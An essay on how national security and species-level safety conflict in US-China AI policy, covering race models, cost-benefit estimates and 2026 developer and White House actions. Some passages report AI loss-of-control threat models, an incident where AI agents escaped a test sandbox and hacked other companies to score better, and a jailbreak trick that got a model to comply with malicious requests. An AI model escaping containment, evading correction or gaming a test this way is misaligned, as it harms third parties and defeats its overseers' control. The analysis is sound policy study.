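# When National Security and the Safety of Humanity Conflict in AI Policy

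## What do national security and species-level safety each ask of AI policy?

Governments that make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) usually have two aims. One is national security, which means protecting one state's people, territory, institutions and power against threats, above all from other states. The other is species-level safety, which means keeping the probability of a global AI catastrophe low, whichever country it starts in. A global AI catastrophe is harm from AI that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends humanity's control over its own future. The same policy often serves both aims, but sometimes they conflict. For example, a government that hurries its laboratories to stay ahead of a rival may make its citizens safer from that rival while raising the risk of a global AI catastrophe for everyone, including those citizens.

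The issue is most pressing for the United States and China. The Associated Press, in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), described the two countries as racing to build ever more powerful models even as they voice their own concerns about the dangers. Gina Raimondo (2026), in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, argues that the United States should outcompete China on the technology while working with it on the risks. Whether a country can do both depends a good deal on the particular decision it faces.

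### The technology and the rivalry

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers make one by feeding a very large amount of data through a network of simple computing units and adjusting the strengths of the connections until the output is useful. The final strengths are numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

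Publishing a model's weights is hard to undo. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A determined user can also remove the safeguards that developers train into a model, such as refusing to help with an attack. The committees put the cost of doing this to one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. New abilities also reach open models quickly. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

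The abilities of AI models also depend on computing power. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), reports that today's largest models took more than ten billion times as much computing to train as the largest of 2010, and that performance improved steadily over that period. Since late 2024, developers have also improved performance by using more computing when a model is in use, which gives it longer to reason before it answers. Specialised chips are therefore a source of national power. Abilities are also harder to measure, because a model may fail a task in a test that uses little computing but succeed when given more.

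By late 2026 the United States was ahead of China by months, though estimates of the gap vary. Epoch AI puts the average since 2023 at seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in November in *Freedom Frequency*'s *America and China*, estimates that American laboratories lead by six to nine months and have roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, relays a much less favourable assessment from Stanford University. The gap in hacking ability may be shorter than the averages suggest. In July, British and American testers found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI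 Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But by September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model held back from general release only five months earlier. The American advantage is widest in hardware. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025. China's advantage is widest in electricity. Wang says it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States. China also has dozens of strong laboratories to America's three leaders, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. The two governments may also have somewhat different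 goals. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful tool and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most valuable tasks at or above human level.

### Whose survival, which threats, how long

National security and species-level safety differ first in whose survival counts. Species-level safety favours no population, whereas a defence ministry is responsible for one and may reasonably accept a danger to others that it would refuse for its own.

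The two also cover different threats. National security covers invasion, espionage, terrorism, blackouts and dependence on a rival's technology, nearly all of which humanity would survive. Species-level safety includes these only when they make a global catastrophe more likely. It also includes dangers that involve no enemy, such as an accident in an ally's laboratory. A security service trained to watch adversaries may pay little attention to such dangers.

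National security and species-level safety also cover different periods. Defence planning can extend decades ahead, as it must for a submarine programme, but governments mostly judge it by the balance of power over the next several years. Species-level safety also concerns future generations, because extinction would prevent them from existing, and even a better government could not later reverse a permanent loss of control.

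This second goal resembles that of *Existential security*, in which the international relations scholar Nathan Sears (2020) proposed a policy framework for protecting humankind. The framework addresses threats of human origin that could cause harm ranging from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. It calls for states and global institutions to act on a timescale of generations, by means that include mutual restraint. Sears thought national security was a poor frame for such threats and warned that applying it "could even exacerbate" them.

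Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, accept that Sears broke new ground but distrust extending security from the nation to the species. Because of its history with the state, the concept of security brings with it the ideas of an enemy, an emergency and exceptional powers. They argue that if these ideas are applied to the whole planet, somebody must decide what humanity's interest is, most likely a powerful state or an elite that presents its own interests as everyone's. They also object to treating risks, which are uncertain and perhaps distant, as threats, which are direct and looming, because a politics of emergency aimed at every possible risk has no obvious limit. These objections seem strong against anyone who claims a mandate to act for the species. They have less force against species-level safety as defined here, which is only a probability and gives nobody any powers,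 but they remain a useful warning about governments that say they are racing on humanity's behalf.

### Three routes to a global AI catastrophe

Loss of control means an AI system acting against the will of the people responsible for it, in a way they cannot stop. Developers train a model by rewarding good results rather than by writing in its aims. This strengthens whatever internal tendencies produce those results, so a system can score well while having tendencies that its makers neither chose nor can see. They can correct a weak system or switch it off, but a system better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking might anticipate the correction and evade it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call loss of control the default outcome if developers soon build AI that far surpasses people in every strategically relevant activity, and they think human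 extinction would probably follow. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long been among the most pessimistic on the subject, and their confidence rests largely on arguments about systems more capable than any yet built. Whatever the probability, a system that escaped its developers' control in one country would endanger people in every country.

AI misuse by small groups is dangerous because AI can make scarce skills common. Building a biological weapon has required trained people, few of whom want to do it, and a model that supplies the expertise weakens that restraint. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon considers such misuse a greater danger from AGI than war between the major powers. Barnett and Scher add that biological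 weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. AI supplied scarce skills on a smaller scale in South Korea in the autumn of 2026, when an attacker breached several of the largest banks within days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a freely available Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The banks were targets of national importance, but the breaches were very far from a global catastrophe, and making a pathogen also requires laboratory work that no download provides.

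AI could lead to war between great powers if it made a nuclear-armed state doubt that it could still retaliate after an attack. Pruet and colleagues give the example of submarines, whose value as a deterrent depends on staying hidden. If AI sped up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress in the next ten years, and a submarine fleet designed to stay hidden for decades might be detectable soon after it sailed. Fearon doubts that AGI could deliver a reliable disarming strike, because the defender can use decoys, randomise its movements and cut its systems off from networks, and because the attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observes that stability depends on what leaders believe. Even if Fearon is right about the technology, a government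 might attack first because it mistakenly believes that a rival is about to disarm it.

Barnett and Scher separately list another danger, a stable authoritarian regime over the whole world. If it were permanent, it would meet the definition of a global AI catastrophe, since most of humanity would have lost control of its future. The AI company Anthropic says that democracies must lead in AI, and warns that otherwise authoritarian governments will set the rules and use the best models for repression. Someone who finds that outcome both likely and irreversible has a species-level reason, not just a selfish one, to want one side to win.

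### Why rivals make each other less safe

Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for a common trap in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, the others respond, and all end up worse off. This can happen even when no government wants a war, because none can be sure what the others' preparations are for.

AI makes that doubt hard to remove. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, note that its civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. Unlike a missile silo, a data centre can serve both a bank and a military command. Even proposals for caution can look hostile to the other side. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but also for keeping US restrictions on China's chip purchases.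 According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and a state-run newspaper called the essay a Cold War playbook.

Relative gains, meaning gains measured against a rival's, are a separate obstacle. A state can refuse a deal that helps both sides because it helps the other side more. For example, an agreement might halve the chance of a severe AI accident in both countries but cut the leading country's lead (the time its best developers are ahead of the rival's) from eight months to four. A leader who thinks the lead decides everything would still turn it down. ABC News reports that President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation ahead in AI "wins".

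### A test for a real conflict

National security and the safety of humanity conflict when the option that most improves one state's security leaves the world with a higher chance of catastrophe than another available option would. As a hypothetical example, if a government's best option for its own security carries a 3 percent chance of a global catastrophe and a somewhat less secure option carries a 2 percent chance, the size of the conflict is one percentage point. When there are many options, the same one will seldom be best for both goals, so many conflicts will meet this definition but be too small to matter. The important considerations are the size of the gap and how much security the state would give up to close it.

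The test compares a policy only with the available options. A treaty that the rival would never sign is not one of them, and a policy does not fail the test merely because we can imagine a better world.

Keeping dangerous models from terrorists serves both national security and species-level safety. If a model could guide an amateur through building a pathogen, guarding its weights would protect the country that developed it and lower the risk everywhere else. But the two goals can conflict when a state benefits from publishing its models. The House Homeland Security Committee describes China's release of open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on its technology, and a state with such a motive may be slow to admit that a model has become too dangerous to publish.

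The two goals diverge when a government considers racing for dominance in AI. Barnett and Scher compare a US National Project, in which Washington races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide, with an internationally coordinated halt. They rate the risk of misuse as low under both, since the project would also limit who has the technology. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high under the project and low under the halt. If the project were the best course for American security and the halt were available, there would be a large conflict between the two goals.

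Both conditions are open to dispute. The ratings are coarse judgements by people who favour a halt, and a halt is an option only if China and others would join and stick to it. An American official could also accept every rating and reject the project on national grounds alone, because a war or an uncontrolled AI would kill Americans too.

Governments seldom face a choice as stark as that one. The more usual decisions are narrower, and on each of them the two goals pull in these directions:

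| Policy choice | National security | Species-level safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | Keep or widen the lead | Go no faster than safety methods allow |
| Secrecy around AI laboratories | Hide methods and abilities from rivals | Let outsiders see dangers and check safeguards |
| Safety research | Hold back what could strengthen a rival | Share what makes any country's models safer |
| Accidents and software weaknesses | Keep them quiet, or keep them for use | Warn everyone exposed, quickly |
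| Protection of weights and AI projects | Block theft and sabotage by anyone | Block theft, and leave rivals enough sight to stay calm |
| Verification (checking that parties keep an agreement) | Reveal as little as possible | Reveal enough to prove compliance |
| Exports of chips and models | Withhold from rivals, supply allies | Contain dangerous abilities, and keep rivals willing to cooperate |

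## When does a country's best choice raise the risk for everyone?

A government can want a low chance of catastrophe and still do best for its own country by choosing a policy that raises that chance, because the country gets most of the benefit of developing AI quickly while people everywhere share the danger. A simple game shows how this works and when it stops being true.

### Two states and a choice of speed

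Suppose two states are competing to develop advanced AI first, and each can go fast or carefully. At equal speed, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one goes fast, its chance rises to 70 percent. Speed leaves less time for safety work, so the chance of a catastrophe that ruins both is 4 percent if both are careful, 10 percent if one goes fast and 16 percent if both do. Each state values its own win at 100, its rival's win at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. These numbers are invented.

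A state's expected value is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the average value of the possible wins, weighted by their likelihood. If both states are careful, each expects 0.96 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 67.2. A state that goes fast against a careful rival expects 0.90 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40) = 73.8. The last column below shows the value of each case to an observer who does not mind who wins and so values either win at 100.

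| This state | Its rival | Chance of catastrophe | Value to this state | Value to the observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 4% | 67.2 | 96 |
| Fast | Careful | 10% | 73.8 | 90 |
| Careful | Fast | 10% | 52.2 | 90 |
| Fast | Fast | 16% | 58.8 | 84 |

A state gains 6.6 points by going fast, whatever its rival does. So both go fast and end up with 58.8 points each, when each would have had 67.2 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither government misjudged the risk, yet the chance of catastrophe has quadrupled and neither is more likely to win than before. The observer loses six points each time a state speeds up.

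Economists call harm that a decision causes to others an externality, and the usual example is pollution. Here, when one state speeds up against a careful rival, its better odds of winning shift 11.5 points from the rival to itself. The extra risk takes away 4.9 of the fast state's points and another 3.5 of the rival's. The fast state counts its own share of the danger, but that share is too small to stop it, since it still gains 6.6 points overall while its rival loses 15 in total. Countries outside the race also bear the extra risk, though they had no chance of winning.

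### When caution pays

Much depends on how bad it would be for the rival to win. If the value of that outcome is v instead of 40, then against a careful rival, going fast is worth 63 + 0.27v and being careful is worth 48 + 0.48v. These are equal when v is about 71, and the threshold is the same against a fast rival. Above it, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the conflict disappears without a treaty. Close allies may already value each other's success that highly. Rivals could move in that direction by promising to share the gains. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) recommends this as one way to end a race, though it would be hard to hold a state with a decisive lead to such a promise.

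Suppose the value is 40 again but speed is more dangerous, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if one state goes fast and 24 percent if both do. Against a careful rival, going fast is now worth 65.6 and being careful 67.2. Against a fast rival, going fast is worth 53.2 and being careful only 46.4. Each state does best to match the other, so this is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and both states prefer the careful one. The game changes because the first state to speed up now adds 16 percentage points of risk and the second only four, so a government that expects its rival to race can reduce the risk only slightly by being careful. With these numbers, a state should be careful only if it is at least 81 percent sure that its rival will be.

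*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a formula for when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a coordination game. Let A be the value of building AGI first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a careful state beats a fast one, and c the shared harm if either state goes fast. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game when it is smaller. This product is what a state gains by speeding up against a careful rival, which is the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the difference in value between first and second. In this model, one fast state causes all of c, so a state facing a fast rival always goes fast too.

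*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, considers states that either build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task) or build nothing. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 percent risk of catastrophe is enough to make mutual restraint stable. At a 15 percent risk, the catastrophe needs to be only about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. How bad it would be to lose does not affect these thresholds, because a rival that has stopped cannot win.

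*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a 15 percent risk, but in its model a state that pauses can still win, so it gains less by racing. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with a fairly predictable outcome, a joint pause is stable under the paper's formulas once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state should pause while its rival races only if the catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between those thresholds, the states are in a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other's choice.

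Since low risk encourages racing, better safety methods can backfire. Take the coordination game, in which both states can stay at a 4 percent risk, and suppose that new methods halve every risk, to 2, 10 and 12 percent. Going fast against a careful rival is now worth 73.8, compared with 68.6 for being careful, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Both states would go fast, and the risk would rise from 4 percent to 12. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a similar result from a model by Stafford and colleagues, in which spending on safety encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms and finds that when the hazard is low, no equilibrium keeps them permanently advancing together at the pace of safety research. Better methods do not always backfire. In the original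 prisoner's dilemma, halving every risk lowers the final risk from 16 percent to 8. But a safety advance is worth less than its technical merits suggest if developers respond by going faster.

Even when restraint would be stable, the two sides may fail to reach it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that would each stop if the other did, and note that the players could also be states. If each firm has too little confidence that its rival is rational, neither ever stops, and disaster is certain. Repeated dealings can help. Abraham and colleagues show that a state can deter its rival from speeding up by threatening to race permanently afterwards, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and mutual caution brings better returns in the meantime. The threat loses force as AGI gets closer, because less time remains to carry it out.

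### Racing to the precipice

In practice a developer can give up a little safety or a lot. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and much of the literature builds on its model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and some maximum, μ, and then picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

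A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the invented game above, enmity is 0.6.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team gives up a little safety, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Each unit of added chance is worth s × e, safety times enmity, because it replaces a rival's success with the team's own. The team's loss is the safety it gives up times 1/n, its chance of winning anyway among n teams. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity rises and as more teams join. With μ and enmity both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

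Information changes the result. For two teams, with μ still at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut corners, so some knowledge is more dangerous than none. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team cuts corners only if the runner-up is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information means more danger, but their own formulas show an exception. At the lower level of enmity, two teams that know each other's capability are safer than two that know only their own.

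A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), also qualifies the result. It adds luck to the race and finds that public information is safer than private information unless a small lead nearly decides who wins. Complete ignorance is the safest case, but it is hardly possible for laboratories that test their own models every day.

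The percentages are unreliable as forecasts. In the model, a team can abandon safety altogether, which makes disaster certain, and this exaggerates the danger of most real shortcuts. The model also counts only the winner's precautions, although a losing team's system could cause harm too. The effect of enmity is a more useful finding because it holds at every level of information and governments can act to reduce enmity. Halving enmity lowers the risk in every row of the table, without any improvement in the technology.

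### The Manhattan Trap

In all of these models, a state has a self-interested reason to race if the risk is low enough. But in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be a mistake even for a state that cares only about itself. They wrote shortly after a US congressional commission had recommended developing AGI before anyone else through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

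They grant the two premises that they think the case for racing depends on. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. The second is that states are rational, understand this advantage and put their own survival first. They then give three reasons why anyone who accepts these premises should expect a race to go badly.

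One risk is war, because a state that expects its nuclear deterrent to become worthless has a strong reason to attack its rival's project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes that it hopes will stay limited. The racing state could avoid an attack if its rival did not understand the stakes, but that contradicts the second premise. Secrecy would not work, because the data centres would be too large to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

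Another risk is loss of control. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers could presumably defeat its makers. It would also have to improve extremely quickly, or else other states would keep up and nobody would have a decisive advantage. That would leave very little time to develop ways to control it.

The last danger arises if a country wins the race. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, an agency or a project leader, would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, and the country could lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

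Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to, which makes this a coordination game that they call a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so they think even very imperfect verification could be enough. In the riskier version of the invented game, the threshold was 81 percent. Neither figure is based on data, and how intrusive an agreement would have to be depends heavily on which is closer to the truth.

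The premise of decisive advantage may be false, because James Fearon's reasons for thinking that a defender could frustrate a disarming strike apply here too. If it is false, both the case for racing and the case against it weaken. That would leave competition for a general technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman do not oppose and think arms control is unlikely to restrain. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology, reports that scholars tend not to regard this broader competition as an arms race, because AI has so many uses. The argument against racing therefore counts against a crash programme for superintelligence but does not settle most other questions in AI policy.

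Katzke and Futerman's other premise, that a state fears domination by a rival as much as human extinction, is a judgment about values. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same assumption in its own model but concedes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If restraint means that both sides stop, only a race can bring defeat, so treating defeat as less bad than extinction could make racing more tempting when the risk of catastrophe is low. In the invented game, a milder defeat had the opposite effect because restraint meant only that both sides slowed down. One of them still won, so a state that minded losing less had less reason to hurry.

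Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which the best choice for a country differs from the best choice for humanity. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. If it does not build one, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad will build. But if China's chance of losing control were also 10 percent, American restraint would cut humanity's risk from loss of control from 10 percent to 2 percent. Building would be safer for humanity only if China's chance of losing control were above 50 percent.

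Abraham and colleagues also find that mutual restraint can be stable, but Tan objects that their model describes the choice as it looks before a race begins. The same objection applies to the Manhattan Trap. Once the race is under way, Tan argues, each side assumes the other will accelerate. A state then faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it deploys its system or waits, so the risk doesn't affect its decision, and even a much worse catastrophe would deter nobody. Each state also counts only its own losses, though both would suffer. This argument seems right if the rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system, but it fails if one side's restraint lowers the overall risk, as it does in the invented game. Still, it is a reason to seek an agreement early, before either government has concluded that the other will not stop.

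### What national interest would pay for

A state that cared only about its own people would still lose them in a global catastrophe. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate what avoiding that loss is worth to the United States, using the cost-benefit method that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. The package would cost less than $400 billion, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

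The world will have fewer than nine billion people over that decade, so each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe would be at least five in nine. Among 330 million Americans, the package would save about 181,500 lives on average. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a life saved is $7 million, which puts the benefit at $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. Counting only Americans alive today lowers it to $517 billion, still well above the cost. On the assumptions they find more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

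The reduction in risk is the weakest number because nobody can measure it. They defend it as modest, since it assumes only that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds consistent with the evidence, or 0.1 percentage points. Their conservative calculation would still break even if the reduction were about 0.06 percentage points.

If the United States added six percentage points to the risk by racing, as each state does in the invented game, the expected loss of American lives alone would be worth about $39 trillion under the same valuation. That figure is rough because agencies derive the value of a life from what people pay to avoid much smaller dangers. Even so, a government that made this calculation would demand a very large benefit from speed before accepting such a risk.

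National interest therefore justifies a good deal of caution but leaves out most of the people at stake. Americans would be about 3.7 percent of a world of nine billion, so a purely American analysis leaves out roughly 96 percent of the lives that the package would save. A purely Chinese one would leave out about 84 percent, since China has about 1.4 billion people. Even a deal that served both countries perfectly would give no weight to the other four-fifths of humanity. The share left out is smaller if lives are valued in money, because people in richer countries can pay more to avoid a given risk, and larger if future generations count.

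This neglect matters for measures too expensive for one country but worthwhile for the world. On the conservative assumptions, the United States should pay up to $646 billion for a 0.1-point reduction. If every life counted the same as an American one, the world should pay up to about $17.6 trillion. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure, which would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a coalition of countries could split the cost. They also see a case for counting foreign lives directly, and note that the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions.

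Governments may also disagree about how large the risk is. Shulman and Thornley observe that in that case, the government that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to deploy, and everyone else is exposed to the consequences of its error.

Their method works best for measures whose value does not depend on a rival's response. For example, the United States can benefit from funding AI safety research whatever China does. If it slows its own laboratories, the benefit depends partly on whether Chinese laboratories slow down too, and it would lose part of a lead whose value no agency knows how to estimate.

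## Should a country slow down while its rival keeps going?

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI say that the lead is good for safety. A country far ahead can stop to check its systems, while one with a rival close behind may feel that it can't. On this view, the careful course is to go fast now and use the lead to be more cautious later, when the systems are most dangerous.

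Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to decide the military balance and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). But he also wanted the United States to have a long enough lead to give some of it up for safety work. He thought a two-year lead might leave room for that, but a two-month lead would leave none.

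*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, uses the same reasoning. It estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, and argued that in a close race companies will skip safety checks to release sooner and governments will hesitate to regulate them. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on copying, it said, might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also help in safety talks with China. As evidence that it matters who leads, the paper noted that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cited a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but they don't show that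 American laboratories become more careful when they are further ahead.

The argument works only if the lead is long enough to matter, someone uses it for safety work, and the rival doesn't speed up in response.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose a country is seven months ahead of its rival, which is the average US lead since 2023 according to Epoch AI. If it stops and its rival carries on at the same speed, the rival catches up in seven months. If it drops to half speed, the rival needs 14 months, during which the leader makes seven months' worth of progress. Either way, the leader gains seven extra months for safety work.

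More generally, let L be the lead, measured in months of progress at the leader's old speed. If the leader slows to a fraction f of its old speed and the rival moves at r times the leader's old speed, the lead lasts L/(r − f) months. The slowdown gains (1 − f)L/(r − f) months for safety.

Seven months is well short of what Amodei thinks would be useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment, which means getting models to act as their makers intend. The lead Anthropic hopes for would cover this, but the current lead would not, except perhaps at 14 months, the top of Epoch AI's range. A country that uses up its whole lead also ends up level with its rival, in the close race the lead was supposed to prevent.

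The rival's response matters about as much as the size of the lead. Suppose the leader halves its speed and gains seven months if the rival's speed doesn't change. That gain falls to under five months if the rival goes 25 percent faster, and rises to 14 if the rival goes 25 percent slower.

If the United States slowed down, China could realistically slow down too. Anthropic attributes China's closeness partly to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If that is right, slower American progress would leave Chinese laboratories with less to copy, and they would slow down somewhat. But they also have their own talent, and AI now speeds up AI research. In November 2026 the testing organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed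 limit’ on AI* (2026). A Chinese laboratory that reached the same stage could speed up regardless of what American laboratories did.

American progress might also spur China more than American restraint would. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared China's position to sharpening swords while the other side mounted a Gatling gun. This is only one remark, but it is the reaction the security dilemma predicts. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. Advocates of a long lead need an answer, because China can respond while the United States is still building that lead.

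### What developers and the White House have done

Events in 2026 only modestly support the idea that whoever is ahead will use the time to work on safety. Anthropic had promised to hold back its models if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. By June it was proposing that the leading laboratories coordinate to slow or pause the training of frontier models, under strict limits, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. Refusing to stop alone while offering to stop with others is consistent, and it is the sensible policy in a coordination game, but it means that a cautious company's lead does not by itself produce a pause.

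On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its own model training as a result of the accident. Sam Altman, its chief executive and until then a leading advocate of going faster, said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

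A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives. They warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown, in case one became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (text reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

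In September, Amodei went further and called for a slower pace now. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, he wrote, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also thought that a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could, within six to 12 months, take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its promises and report incidents.
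- Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

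The US government did not follow. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that President Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" and led the opposition to new oversight. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House that recommended outside evaluators across the industry. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement 11 weeks after Amodei's essay. A government that wants a lead for its own sake has little reason to use it to slow down, and Trump's statements suggest that his administration sees the lead this way.

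### The waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside laboratories. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, mainly by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The government could block training or releases. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

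The proposal concerns use inside the company because withholding a model from the public does not slow the race much. The developer can still use thousands of copies of it to develop a successor.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen. The Straits Times attributes the gap between this and Amodei's own recommendation to commercial pressure. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. In this case, a leading developer did slow down for safety, though only briefly.

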